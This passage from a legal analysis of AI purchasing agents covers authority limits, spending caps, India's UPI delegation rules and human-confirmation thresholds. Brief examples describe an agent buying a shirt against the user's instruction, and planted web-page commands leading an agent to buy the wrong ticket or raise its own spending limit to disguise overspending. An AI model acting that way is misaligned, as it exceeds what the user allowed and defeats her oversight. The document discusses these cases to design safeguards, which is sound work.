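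| Automatic release (attribution option A) | Company bound if the outcome is expected | Company not bound, and no notice required |
| Joint review (attribution option B) | Company probably bound | Company bound unless it objects promptly and the airline agrees to release it |
| Notice to reject or accept (attribution option C) | Company bound if the outcome is expected | Company not bound unless it accepts, and must give prompt notice either way |
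| Release only with notice (attribution option D) | Company bound if the outcome is expected | Company not bound if it gives prompt notice, otherwise bound |

Option D expressly binds a company to the contract if it fails to give notice. Option C also requires notice but specifies no consequence for failing to give it, so the company presumably is not bound but owes compensation for any loss its silence caused. The draft does not define "prompt" or specify whether the time for notice runs from the purchase or from its discovery.

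The parties can also agree on which software they may use. Under one version of that term, a company that uses other software bears the effects of what that software does and cannot rely on the exception for unexpected outcomes.

### When the seller cannot see the limit

Under the contract test, the airline knows the limit because it signed the contract containing it. A consumer buying one ticket usually has no such contract with the airline, so the main objection to the outside rule is that sellers can't comply with a limit they have no way to see.

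Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using an access token that she may have approved weeks earlier. The retailer sees the valid token but not her instruction, which stays with the agent's provider. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, notes that a seller may have a genuine login, a working payment method and a familiar purchase history, none of which proves that the user authorised this particular purchase.

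Companies that trade with each other have the same difficulty. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes two companies whose agents deal with each other. The limits on the agents' authority and the credit agreement between the companies are kept in documents and separate systems that neither agent can read during a transaction. Existing controls check technical limits, such as credit limits, but not the legal documents.

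American law generally doesn't expect sellers to investigate an agent's authority. *How to Count AIs* cites a 2011 decision under which outsiders need not ask how far that authority extends unless something should make them suspicious. A $1,900 airfare is not suspicious. An unconditional outside rule would make the airline pay for a fault in another company's app, and the airline could protect itself only by refusing agents or checking every order with a human.

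### The German Prokurist

German commercial law protects the other side much more. A business owner can grant someone a broad power of representation called *Prokura*, which the owner must enter in the public commercial register. Section 49 of the Commercial Code fixes the scope of this power. The holder, called a *Prokurist*, can perform every kind of legal act involved in running a commercial business, but needs special permission to sell or mortgage land.

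Under section 50, the owner's limits on this power do not bind third parties, whether they concern the type of transaction, circumstances, time or place. The main exception is a restriction to one branch that trades under its own name. If an owner forbids the Prokurist to sign contracts above €50,000 and she signs one for €200,000, the contract binds the business, though the owner may have a claim against her for disobeying. But German courts refuse to protect a third party who colluded with the Prokurist, knew of the abuse or could not have missed it.

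A similar rule for AI agents would bind the user to the $1,900 ticket and leave her to seek compensation from the provider. But the owner of a German business grants Prokura expressly, to a person she has chosen, and knows how broad it is. A consumer who installs a shopping app has made no comparable decision. The Prokurist also has a job and some assets to lose, which makes her less likely to disobey.

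Section 54 of the same code has a milder rule for employees with ordinary commercial authority. Such an employee can do what the business or task usually involves, and any further restriction counts against an outsider only if the outsider knew or should have known about it. This seems a better model for AI agents because it protects the airline from a limit hidden in an app, while also protecting the user once sellers can readily check her limit.

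### Making the limit visible

Software can send a user's limits to the seller in a form the seller's system can check. Google's AP2 already provides for this when the user is not present. Rida points to the EU's revised digital identity rules, eIDAS 2, under which a website could check an electronic attestation of an agent's authority. This depends on implementing rules and a timetable that were still unsettled. The AI AGENT Act would have the US standards agency, NIST, identify or develop protocols for delegating authority within verifiable limits.

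With such systems available, the outside rule could apply only when the seller's system received the limit or could have checked it with ordinary effort. The user in variant B would be bound, as under article 8, because her $500 limit never left the app. But the court could decide this by looking at what data reached the seller instead of asking what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have suspected.

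Sellers may prefer not to know a buyer's limit, so *How to Count AIs* proposes requiring agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them, at least in high-risk fields such as finance and health care. For cheap goods, verification might cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

Buyers also have a reason to keep their limits private. An airline that can read a $500 limit knows roughly what the user will pay and could quote her $495. A better system would show the airline only whether an order is within the limit. Card payments work much like this, since a declined payment does not reveal the cardholder's exact limit. A seller could still find the limit by trying one price after another, so the system would have to restrict repeated attempts.

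### When the settings are a poor guide

Many users will never open their agent's settings. For them, a default limit of $500 is the provider's choice, but actual authority is supposed to come from what the user conveyed. The outside rule can still use the figure, because the user has not agreed to anything higher. The inside rule is harder to justify. A provider that earns commissions from sellers has a reason to set high limits, and under the inside rule those limits would increase what its customers owe.

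One solution is to apply the inside rule only to settings that the user actively confirmed, and to let sellers see whether she did. If she did not, a seller would have to prove authority in the ordinary way. Blank settings also need a rule, because an agent with no recorded price limit would otherwise appear to have unlimited authority. The law could set a fallback amount, or presume authority only up to what such a task usually costs.

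Settings can also contradict the instruction. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes authority in agency law as a continuing process of interpretation, because instructions are never complete, and predicts that AI agents will need something similar. On this view, the settings are only one piece of evidence about what the user wanted. In the shirt example, if the user's settings allow purchases up to $30, the inside rule binds her to a $28 shirt that she expressly told the agent not to buy.

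Relying on the settings may be acceptable when it protects a retailer that received an apparently normal order. It would be a poor way to judge the provider, which had the user's instruction and whose software ignored it. Between user and provider, the user's latest specific instruction should prevail over a general setting.

A user's messages can also grant more authority than her settings do. A user with a $500 limit might write "get me on that flight whatever it costs", and the agent might then pay $700. The message is good evidence of wider authority, but only the user and her provider have it. If a rule made them disclose the settings but not the messages, she could withhold the message and return the ticket if her plans changed. It would be simpler for the agent to refuse to buy until she raised the limit, so that the settings and the instruction agreed.

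Commands hidden on a web page could also manipulate the agent into buying, say, a $480 ticket to the wrong city. The purchase is within the settings, so the user is presumed to be bound by it. As under article 8, she should be released if she proves that the airline planted the commands, but not if a stranger planted them and the airline is innocent.

If an agent's purchase exceeds a visible limit, the user doesn't have to prove that the agent was manipulated, which helps her because she may never find out why it overspent. She loses this advantage if the agent can change its own settings. Planted text could make the agent raise the limit to $5,000 before buying, and the record would then show a purchase within the limit. AP2 keeps language models out of the screen where a user gives consent. The presumption should probably apply only to settings with similar protection.

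Agents may also give part of a task to other agents. If the user's agent, limited to $500, passes the booking to a travel agent program whose own settings allow $2,000, and the airline checks only the travel program, the booking could exceed the user's limit. An agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it has, so the lowest limit in the chain should apply. *How to Count AIs* describes how this could work. The agent that holds the main key gives the others narrower digital tokens, such as one that allows purchases up to $100 and another that allows an agent only to read data. The seller checks the token and doesn't need to know which agent is using it.

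*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary of the June discussion draft by the Office of Senator Mark Warner, describes a stricter rule, under which an agent could not delegate any of its authority without the user's "express, specific, and revocable consent". This would prevent a chain of agents from growing without the user's knowledge. It could also be a nuisance, because AI agents already divide work among copies of themselves, and the user might have to decide whether each copy counts as a new agent.

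### What a signed record proves

A digital signature lets others check who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it since. For purchases by agents, Fortune's article proposes that the provider sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task. The provider would keep the user's original request and translate it into limits that other systems can enforce. For the shirt, the limits would be a 15-minute search, no purchase, and no transfer of buying power to another agent. The user would see and approve these limits before the agent began.

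In variant B, such a record would be strong evidence that the limit was $500 when the agent bought the ticket. To prove that the airline received the limit, the user would also need evidence from the airline, such as a signed acknowledgement. The signature would not prove that she approved the limit herself, since someone else might have been using her unlocked phone.

Records of what the agent was allowed to do also have to be linked to records of what it did. The Delaware draft would require the AI manager to keep a signed record of its every action, but a list of actions does not by itself show that they were authorized. *Law at the Speed of AI* finds that companies lack records tying each act to the agent that performed it and the authority that agent had at the time.

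Even complete records can leave the meaning of an instruction in doubt. FBT Gibbons describes an office that tells its agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent buys a substitute from a new seller and pays extra for overnight delivery, staying within its spending limit and its rule on substitutes. A signed record could prove that the purchase complied with the settings, but not that "the usual toner" included a different product from an unfamiliar seller. Under the inside rule, the office would still have to pay the seller, and the provider would rely on the same record if the office complained.

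## Limits on how much an agent may spend

A spending limit is probably the easiest of an agent's settings for a user to understand and for software to check. But the $500 limit in the flight example could have three different legal meanings, each leading to a different result in variant B.

An authority cap is an amount above which the agent's act does not bind the user. If $500 is an authority cap and is effective against the airline, the user owes nothing for the $1,900 ticket. The airline has to refund the whole fare and take back the seat, which it might be unable to resell.

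A payment cap is an amount above which the payment system refuses a transaction. If the user's card had a $500 limit, the bank would decline the $1,900 charge and the airline would not issue a ticket. Nobody would lose money, though the user would still need a flight. But a payment cap does not limit what she can owe. If a hotel confirms a $1,900 booking in January and charges the card in March, it may already have a contract with her when the bank declines the charge, and it could then demand the money another way.

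A liability cap is the most the user can lose through the agent, even if the contract binds her. Under a $500 cap, the airline has a valid contract for $1,900, but the user bears only $500 of the cost. The rule has to specify who covers the other $1,400, which could be the airline, the provider or an insurer. It also has to specify what happens to the ticket, since otherwise she could fly on a $1,900 fare for $500.

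### Limits per purchase, period, seller and category

A limit per purchase restricts the size of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. An agent stuck in a loop could place twenty orders of $499 under a $500 limit, for a total of $9,980. If the limit is an authority cap, every order would bind the user.

A limit per period restricts total spending. If the user adds a monthly limit of $1,000, the payment system refuses the third order, which would bring the total to $1,497. A monthly limit alone would let the agent spend the whole $1,000 on one bad purchase, so users also need a limit per purchase. If the monthly limit resets each calendar month, the agent can spend $1,000 on 31 October and another $1,000 on 1 November. A rolling 30-day limit would prevent this.

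With a monthly limit, the most a user can lose is roughly that limit multiplied by the number of agents that have their own limit and by the number of months before she notices. If she has three agents with monthly limits of $1,000 each and checks their spending once a quarter, she could lose $9,000, nearly as much as the twenty orders.

A limit per seller helps against a dishonest shop or a website with planted commands, because it caps how much the agent can lose there. It is weaker against a business that trades under several names.

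Category limits usually rely on merchant category codes, four-digit numbers that the card industry assigns to sellers by their main line of business. Because the code describes the seller rather than the goods, a user who restricts her agent to grocery stores prevents it from buying airline tickets, but it can still buy gift cards at a supermarket or a dozen eggs for $31.43.

### Split orders

An agent may split a purchase without intending to avoid a limit. It might buy two one-way tickets at $480 each when told to book a return flight under a $500 limit. Sellers can also split orders, and they have a motive to. An airline that can read the $500 limit could charge a $1,900 fare as four payments of $475.

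Payment systems can prevent much of this with a limit per period, which counts the total spent however the seller divides the order. An authority cap needs a rule that treats linked purchases as one. EU procurement law has such a rule for public bodies, which may not subdivide a purchase so that it escapes the procurement rules unless they have objective reasons. A rule for agents could add together purchases from the same seller, for the same purpose, within a few days. All four payments to the airline that divided its own fare would then fall outside the agent's authority. This seems fair, since the airline knew the real price.

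The rule is harder to apply when two airlines each sell one leg of the trip and neither knows about the other's sale. Any monthly authority cap has the same problem. The seller that receives the third $499 order cannot know about the first two unless it can check with a central system how much the agent has left to spend. Sellers that accept cards already do something similar when they ask the bank to approve a payment. Limits per period therefore seem to work better as payment caps than as authority caps.

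A bank counts only the money that passes through it. An agent with cards from two banks has two monthly limits, and perhaps only the provider can add up all the spending.

### India's limits for software

India has put several of these limits into its national instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs. UPI processed almost 25 billion transactions in August 2026, according to *India's UPI Could Add Agentic Payments for Everyday Transactions* (Grant, 2026).

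NPCI first wrote the limits for people, in its circular *Introduction of "UPI Circle"* (2024), which let an account holder authorize someone she trusts to pay from her account. The arrangement was meant for people who relied on cash because they did not manage money through their own account. Under full delegation, the other person can complete payments alone, up to ₹5,000 each and ₹15,000 a month. Under partial delegation, he can only start a payment. The account holder completes it with her PIN, and the ordinary UPI limits apply.

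On 8 October 2025, NPCI issued a further circular that opened UPI Circle to connected devices and software. Dubey, in *UPI on Internet of Things*, reports that this includes AI-based software. According to her and to the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co, the main conditions are:

- A single payment cannot exceed ₹5,000 (about $53), and each device or software profile can spend at most ₹15,000 (about $158) a month.
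- In the first 24 hours after the user links the device or software, its payments cannot exceed ₹5,000 in total.
- Payments can go only to merchants in India, so transfers to individuals and payments abroad are excluded.
- The user can link up to five devices or software profiles. She must consent through two-factor authentication, with the two devices close together.
- NPCI must have approved the device or software, and the user's bank must check its identity before each debit.
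- The delegation ends automatically after six months without use.

The monthly limit prevents the simplest form of order splitting. Twenty payments of ₹4,990 would total ₹99,800, but the system should refuse the fourth because the first three use ₹14,970 of the limit. The 24-hour limit gives the user a day to notice that she has linked a faulty or fraudulent agent before it can spend much. The requirement to keep two devices close together seems better suited to a car or a television than to software in a data centre.

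The limits are weaker when a user links several software profiles. Five profiles with ₹15,000 each could spend ₹75,000 a month between them. A user who wants a lower total has to reduce the individual limits or link fewer profiles.

The amounts for software are also the same as those for people in the 2024 circular, without adjustment for inflation. That makes them easy to explain, but people and software go wrong in different ways. A relative who has bought the wrong thing twice will probably stop and ask, while a faulty program can use up its monthly allowance in a minute. A daily limit after the first 24 hours would give the user more time to react.

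These payment caps do not determine whether the user is bound by an order whose payment failed, and they give the user little protection when a payment below the cap succeeds. Dubey writes that the account holder remains liable, and she expects disputes over whether software exceeded its delegated authority or misread what the user wanted. A later section covers India's proposals for dividing such losses.

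Caps this low also block useful purchases. In the flight example, the Indian limits would stop the $1,900 and $460 tickets, but also the one the user asked for, since $400 is about ₹38,000. Under these rules an agent can order groceries and taxis but can't arrange most travel.

If the user can approve the purchase herself, as the account holder does under partial delegation, a blocked payment usually delays her by a few minutes. It does more harm if she is asleep when her agent tries to rebook a cancelled flight. She could avoid this by raising the limit for the trip, for airlines only, until she gets home. A fixed national maximum does not allow that, which is a reason to let users raise a cap deliberately and for a limited time.

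### Reserve Pay

UPI also has a feature called Reserve Pay. NPCI's *Brand Guideline* explains that the user blocks an amount for one merchant, who can then take several payments from it. The money can come from a bank account, a credit card or an approved credit line. In an example from the Indian payment company Cashfree, a customer reserves ₹10,000 with her PIN, and the merchant then collects ₹3,000, ₹3,500 and ₹3,500 for three orders without her entering the PIN again.

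For most merchants, the maximum is ₹10,000 for up to 90 days. Any money left at the end becomes available to the customer again. Refunds go back to the customer but do not restore the limit. If an agent orders the wrong item for ₹3,000 and the merchant refunds it, the agent has ₹7,000 left to spend there. This could be a nuisance when an agent makes mistakes, but it also stops the agent from buying and returning things indefinitely.

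Reserve Pay limits spending per seller, over time and by category. Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* list nine permitted merchant category codes, including those for grocery stores, pharmacies, fast food and taxis but not airlines. According to the same page, banks currently allow each user only one reserve at a time. This limits a user's total exposure to ₹10,000, but it also prevents them from giving one agent a grocery budget and another a taxi budget.

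Splitting an order into smaller payments does not get around the limit, because every payment comes out of the same reserved sum. But the reserve alone does not ensure that the merchant delivers what the user wanted. Merchants do not have to notify the user before taking a payment, although they do under UPI's system for recurring payments. NPCI does require a notification whenever money leaves the reserve.

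Payment companies disagree about how a customer can stop further payments. NPCI's guideline requires an option to cancel the reserve. Cashfree tells merchants that customers can do this in their UPI app, while Pine Labs tells them that customers have to ask the merchant. This matters when an agent malfunctions, because a customer who sees a strange purchase should be able to stop the next one without the merchant's help.

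AI agents already use these tools. In June 2026, Pine Labs launched a protocol called P3P, which lets an agent make UPI payments without asking again once the consumer has authorised it. The first platform to use it lets an agent buy gold when the price reaches a target, according to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). Razorpay, another payment company, has worked with NPCI and OpenAI on purchases inside ChatGPT using UPI Circle and Reserve Pay. The online grocer Bigbasket was among the first merchants to take part.

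### The Unified Agent Protocol

NPCI has been preparing a common standard for such payments, the Unified Agent Protocol. It would let agents make small payments without the user approving each one, according to *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Users would set the amount, the types of purchase and the conditions for buying, according to Payment Expert's *UPI agents could soon make payments on users' behalf*.

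The protocol would probably build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and NPCI might change the ₹10,000 and 90-day limits for agents. Groceries are a likely first use. Later, agents might respond to sales or invest when a price reaches a set level, according to Apetrei (2026) in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*. Higher limits will matter more for these later uses, but they will also make mistakes more expensive, and an investment that has lost value is much harder to return than groceries.

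NPCI planned to launch the protocol at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September 2026. The evening before, it told the payments industry that the launch was on hold because the protocol still needed clearance from the Reserve Bank of India, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). NPCI expected to spend the next few months working on user protection and on liability for agents' errors, then seek approval again. Until the Reserve Bank approves the protocol, agents on UPI must work within the existing limits.

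Besides capping payments, the design described by Business Standard would have NPCI register and verify agents, and would establish the limits of each agent's authority and who is accountable if it exceeds them. If merchants could check those limits, the same figure could serve as both a payment cap and an authority cap. A user whose agent exceeded it would then be protected even if the payment went through by mistake.

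### Caps that companies set themselves

Companies also set limits where no law requires them. In May 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood launched a credit card for AI agents, which gives the agent its own virtual card number. Robinhood (2026) says that only the customer controls the spending limit. She can approve each purchase in the app or let the agent buy without her approval. The second option requires a monthly limit, according to the help page *Agentic Credit Card*. She can also ask for an alert when the agent spends more than an amount she picks (Fortune, 2026).

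ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that Robinhood's default limit is $100 a month for each AI provider. Robinhood's help page gives no default amount, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, the default would block a purchase that Robinhood uses as an example, in which an agent buys sneakers as soon as the price falls below $300.

A low default mainly protects people who never open their settings. Those who want to spend more have to choose a figure, and that choice is better evidence that they meant to give the agent that much. This is little trouble for them if they can change the limit in a minute. A default of $5,000 would cause fewer refusals, but many customers would have that much at risk without having thought about it.

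The Robinhood card's two main settings, approval and a monthly limit, do not include a limit per purchase. In one of the company's examples, a customer's message asks her agent for a dog toy for no more than $30. The card's monthly limit would not stop the agent from spending $90 on the toy.

Setting the limit at $100 did not mean she agreed to this. Choosing a maximum does not mean approving everything below it, just as someone with a $10,000 credit limit has not asked anyone to spend $10,000. Robinhood's help page, however, tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for their agents' purchases, and that relying on the monthly limit alone "is your decision".

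The inside rule would still bind her to a seller who could not have known about the $30, but it should not excuse the agent's provider. A law or contract could provide that a spending limit alone is not consent to purchases that depart from the user's instructions.

Robinhood also offers a trading account for agents, separate from the customer's other investments. The agent can use only the money the customer deposits there. As long as the agent cannot borrow or bet on falling prices, the customer can't lose more than the deposit, even though Robinhood's terms put the whole risk on the customer. The payment cap therefore also limits the customer's liability, without any special rule of law.

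### The Roman peculium

Roman law had a comparable arrangement for slaves, people whom the law treated as property. A slave could own nothing, but his master could let him trade with a fund of money or goods, called a *peculium*, which still belonged to the master. If the slave did not pay a debt, the creditor could sue the master, who was liable only up to the value of the fund at the time of judgment.

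The master also had to pay for anything he had gained from the transaction. If a slave borrowed money and used it to repair the master's house, the master owed that money even if the fund was empty.

Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, adapted this idea in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), proposing a "digital peculium", a fund to pay an artificial agent's obligations. As he describes it, the Roman rule balanced the interests of masters, who did not want their slaves' business to ruin them, and of the people who traded with slaves, who wanted to be paid. The idea does not require software to own property, because the peculium belonged to the master. The A-corp proposed in *How to Count AIs* reaches a similar result through company law, since its owner normally loses only what she has put into it.

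Suppose the user in variant B had put $500 in such a fund. If she doesn't take the flight, the airline keeps $500 and has to return $1,400. If she does take it, the Roman rule on gains prevents her from travelling at the airline's expense. A court would still have to decide whether her gain is the full $1,900 or only the $400 or so she would otherwise have spent on a flight.

Roman masters did not always have this protection, however. A master who authorised a particular contract was liable for all of it, and one who put a slave in charge of a shop was liable for contracts within that business. A user who tells her agent to book a flight looks rather like a master who authorised a contract, although the contract she authorised was much cheaper than the one the agent made. The peculium seems to fit an agent that trades freely with a separate fund, as in Robinhood's trading account, better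 than one sent to buy a specific thing.

The slave also had reasons to look after the fund, since he could sometimes use it to buy his freedom and could expect punishment if he wasted it. An AI agent has no similar stake in the money, so a digital fund limits the user's losses without making the agent any more careful.

### Whether sellers would accept the risk

Sellers already deal with companies whose owners are not personally liable for the debts. They protect themselves by checking the company's finances, asking for payment in advance or requiring a personal guarantee from the owner. They would probably do the same with AI agents.

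For a simple purchase, the risk is easy to manage if the seller can see the fund. An airline that knows the agent has $500 will refuse to sell it a $1,900 ticket. This refusal has the same effect as a payment cap, so the liability cap never applies.

If the airline can't see the fund, the cap entitles the user to reclaim $1,400 after a sale that looked normal. If this happened once in every 1,000 bookings, the airline would lose an average of $1.40 per booking, which it could add to the price. At one in 100, the cost would be $14, a noticeable amount on a $400 ticket. The rate might well rise once customers knew about the rule, since someone whose plans had changed could blame her agent for an expensive ticket. Airlines might reasonably respond by refusing bookings from agents.

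Contracts whose costs appear later are more difficult. A car rental company, for example, does not know when it hands over the keys whether the customer will damage the car, so it would ask for a large deposit or make the user promise to pay whatever the agent's fund does not cover. If the parties can contract out of the cap, such promises could soon become standard and the cap would protect very few people.

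There are good reasons to enforce the cap against a seller only if the seller could have checked it. Roman law had such a rule for shop managers. A master who wanted to restrict a manager's authority had to post a notice in clear letters in front of the shop, where customers could easily read it. Those who dealt with a slave's peculium, the property his master let him manage, had less protection, because its value could change and the master could first deduct what the slave owed him.

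As with a spending limit, the airline needs only a yes or no on whether the fund covers the fare, but the answer has to remain true until the airline receives the money. An agent could have $500 when the airline checks and spend it elsewhere a minute later. Reserve Pay prevents this by blocking the money for one merchant, and Cashfree advertises it to merchants as guaranteed funds, but money reserved for a grocer can't pay for a taxi.

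Guaranteeing payment to a merchant can also conflict with the user's need to stop a faulty agent. If she can cancel the reserve at any time, a merchant that has already shipped the goods may lose its guarantee of payment, but if she needs the merchant's permission to cancel, a dishonest merchant can keep taking money. A sensible compromise would let her block new orders immediately while keeping enough money in reserve to pay for what the merchant has already sent.

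Sellers do not need to see the fund if the provider covers losses above the cap. The airline would keep its $1,900, the user would lose $500, and the provider would pay her the remaining $1,400. That removes the seller's reason to refuse agents, but the provider must be able to afford the payment and a rule must require it to pay.

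## When a human must confirm, and how the amount is set

A spending cap either blocks a purchase or limits what it can cost the user. Confirmation is more flexible, because the agent prepares the purchase and then waits for the user's approval. The confirmation threshold is the amount or type of purchase at which the agent must stop and ask. In the flight example, an agent with a $400 threshold would have shown the user both the $460 and $1,900 fares. She could have refused the second and perhaps accepted the first because the times suited her. The threshold needs to be high enough that the agent doesn't interrupt the user too often, but low enough to catch expensive mistakes.

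### What silence means

Confirmation means that a person approves a particular contract after the agent has worked out its terms and before they bind her. Three other arrangements can look much the same on a phone screen:

- Advance consent covers a class of purchases before the agent has found any of them, as when an Amazon customer orders headphones at $75 or less.
- Under an objection period, the agent announces a particular purchase and goes ahead unless the user stops it in time.
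- A notification tells the user about a purchase but gives her no power to stop it.

Suppose the agent messages the user about the $1,900 fare at 11 p.m., while she is asleep. If the message asks for confirmation, the agent buys nothing until she confirms, and the seat may be gone by morning. If the message starts an eight-hour objection period, the agent may buy the ticket before she wakes up. If the message is only a notification, the purchase would go through even if she were awake to read it.

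An objection period can also run after the purchase, but only if the seller will take the goods back. Amazon could offer 24 hours because it had not yet shipped the goods. An airline selling a non-refundable fare has not agreed to take it back, so the objection period for such a flight has to end before the agent pays.

A clarifying question also differs from a confirmation. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which gives agents a limited number of interruptions, would let an agent ask about the user's intentions but block questions it could answer with its own tools. The agent could ask, for example, "Does the $400 include a checked bag?" The user's answer makes a mistake less likely, but it does not count as approval of whatever fare the agent finds next.

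Authentication proves who someone is. A fingerprint can serve as both authentication and confirmation if the screen shows what the user is buying. Entering a PIN in January to set up future payments proves the user's identity but doesn't confirm any particular purchase in March. The thresholds in payment law mostly concern authentication, so they are only a rough guide to when an agent should ask for confirmation.

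### Article 6 of the European Law Institute's rules

The European Law Institute's Model Rules for consumer contracts build some of these arrangements into the design of the consumer's digital assistant. According to the institute, article 6 preserves the consumer's control by requiring suppliers to implement a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely. Given that purpose, opting out presumably means turning off the assistant rather than just the confirmation or objection step.

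The duty falls on the supplier, which also seems free to choose the model. A supplier that earns a commission on each sale has a reason to prefer the objection model, because it treats silence as approval. It would be safer to require suppliers to offer both models, with confirmation as the default.

The objection model works well for some purchases. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, from an earlier stage of the same project, describes a coffee machine that counts the cups it makes and orders new pods. The price is small and familiar, and waiting a day does no harm. The model works poorly for a last-minute flight, because the user may lose the fare during a long objection period, and a short one may end before she looks at her phone.

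An off switch gives the least protection because it can stop purchases only after the user knows something is wrong. In variant B, she finds out when $1,900 leaves her account.

A confirmation is of little use unless the user can see what she is agreeing to. As a minimum, article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires an online trader to state the main features of the purchase, the total price and the length of any commitment just before the consumer orders. For the flight, the screen should also say that the fare is non-refundable and that it is $60 more than she asked for. That last fact has to come from the agent's side because the airline never saw her instruction. If the screen says only "Buy this flight for $460?", she has to remember that she asked for a $400 fare.

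Sometimes the agent will fail to ask for confirmation. Article 6 places its duty on the supplier, and the airline may not know that the supplier's app failed to ask. The consumer therefore has a complaint against the supplier, but the omission does not obviously release her from the ticket. She would have a better argument under article 22, which limits attribution when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations, because someone whose assistant normally asks first can reasonably expect it to do so. The same reasoning should apply if the supplier uses the objection model and the notice never arrives, because her silence is then not evidence of what she wanted.

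This leaves the airline paying for a fault it could not see, as with the hidden $500 limit. Software could reduce the problem by sending the user's approval with the order. Busch suggests making consent mechanisms a compulsory part of payment protocols. For purchases above the threshold, the airline's system would check for a signed approval, and an airline that sold the ticket without one could fairly lose the sale.

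### The EU's order button

Article 8(2) of the directive also requires the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that she will have to pay, usually by pressing a labelled button. If the trader leaves out this step, the contract does not bind her. Busch reports that it is unsettled whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement for her or whether she must give it herself.

If only a human can acknowledge the payment, a consumer can back out of any purchase her agent completes alone, even a $390 fare that was exactly what she wanted. EU law would then require human confirmation at every price, a threshold of zero that its drafters didn't choose with agents in mind. If the agent can press the button, the rule no longer protects people who shop through agents. Agents that order through a programming interface don't encounter a button.

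Busch wants lawmakers to clarify how an agent can satisfy this requirement. He also raises the possibility of compulsory "circuit-breakers", which would require a human to confirm again above a certain value or for certain types of product. Together, these would let an agent acknowledge small payments and leave large ones to the user, though he does not suggest an amount for the threshold.

### Payments that pass without fresh authentication

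The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), an order of 21 April, sets confirmation thresholds for a related case, recurring payments by card, prepaid account or UPI. The customer registers an "e-mandate", a standing permission for a merchant to collect money, and proves her identity with an additional factor such as a one-time code. After the first payment, the merchant can collect up to ₹15,000 (about $158) at a time without further authentication. The limit is ₹1,00,000 (about $1,050) for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The customer must authenticate each payment above these limits.

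At least 24 hours before each smaller payment, the customer's bank or other payment provider must still tell her the merchant's name, the amount, the time and the reason. She can then opt out of that payment or of the whole mandate. Top-ups for road-toll tags and transit cards are exempt from the advance notice, presumably because a driver at a toll gate can't wait 24 hours for a top-up.

The framework therefore combines advance consent, an objection period and, for large sums, something close to confirmation. An AI agent's weekly grocery order could follow the same pattern, but two details would need care. Refusing a payment takes more effort than accepting it, because the customer must authenticate to opt out but can let the payment proceed by doing nothing. Mandate payments also override any other limits the customer has set, so someone who has capped her card's online spending at ₹2,000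 cannot rely on that cap to stop a ₹10,000 mandate payment. For mandates with varying amounts, she has to set a separate maximum, which the provider must let her do.

The Indian limits apply to each payment separately and do not cover one-off purchases such as the flight. The EU's exemption for small online payments does cover them, but it also depends on the customer's earlier payments. EU payment law normally requires "strong customer authentication", which combines two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Under article 16 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a payment provider may skip this for an online payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier online payments since she last authenticated either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

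Like a limit per period, these counters catch an agent that keeps making small purchases, since a run of €29 orders would soon trigger a request to the user. They reset when the customer authenticates, not on a calendar date. A confirmation rule could work the same way, requiring the agent to ask again once its purchases since the last confirmation reach a certain total.

EU authentication partly serves as confirmation. For an online payment, the customer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the code she approves works only for that combination. For a $1,900 flight, she would see the price and the airline's name, but not necessarily the dates or that the fare is non-refundable. The EU is overhauling its payment law, so the figures may change.

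### The American rule on correcting errors

American law sets no amount above which a human must confirm a purchase, but it gives sellers a reason to ask for confirmation. Section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person undo a mistake she made on a shop's website if the site gave her no chance to correct it. To do so, she must promptly notify the seller, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it.

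A seller can easily avoid this risk by showing a screen that repeats the order and asks the buyer to accept it, as the act's official commentary describes. The seller is then safe from section 10(2), even if the buyer clicks past an obvious typing error. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that companies cannot use contract terms to get around the rule, and gives this as a reason to build in confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size.

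Section 10(2) covers only an error "made by the individual" in dealing with the electronic agent "of another person". The forum reads it more broadly than that, as letting people avoid their shopping agents' purchases if they had no chance to catch an error. In variant B, the user made no error, since her own app failed to apply her limit. The commentary treats a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error and leaves it to any security procedure the parties have agreed on, or otherwise to the general law of mistake. Section 10(2) therefore probably doesn't help her in either variant.

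The outcome is less certain when the user makes a mistake in her instruction. Suppose she asks for a flight on 12 June when she means 12 July. The error is hers, but she made it in dealing with her own agent, not the airline's system. She might argue that the agent belongs to the provider, which runs it. Even if she is right, the section would at most let her take back what she told the provider, and the airline would still have the order.

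A customer who enters a target price of $750 instead of $75 has a much better case if the seller supplies the agent. When Amazon's assistant buys something that Amazon itself sells, she has made the error while using the seller's software. The box that customers tick to confirm the target price would then matter legally, because it gives them the chance to correct the figure.

The rule works less well when both sides use software. The airline's system can display an adequate confirmation screen, and the buyer's agent can accept it without any person seeing it. To cover such cases, a legislature would have to extend section 10(2) to errors by the buyer's own agent and require that a human have the opportunity to correct them.

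### Deriving an amount

None of these rules includes a method for choosing a confirmation threshold for AI agents. One option is to compare the cost of asking the user with the loss that asking would prevent. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed inputs.

Let V be the price, p the chance that the purchase is wrong, and λ (lambda) the share of the price that the user cannot recover. If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is p × λ × V. Asking prevents this loss only if the user notices the mistake, which she does with probability d. Asking therefore saves p × λ × d × V on average. If interrupting her costs c, the agent should ask when the saving is larger than c, which means when

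V > c / (p × λ × d)

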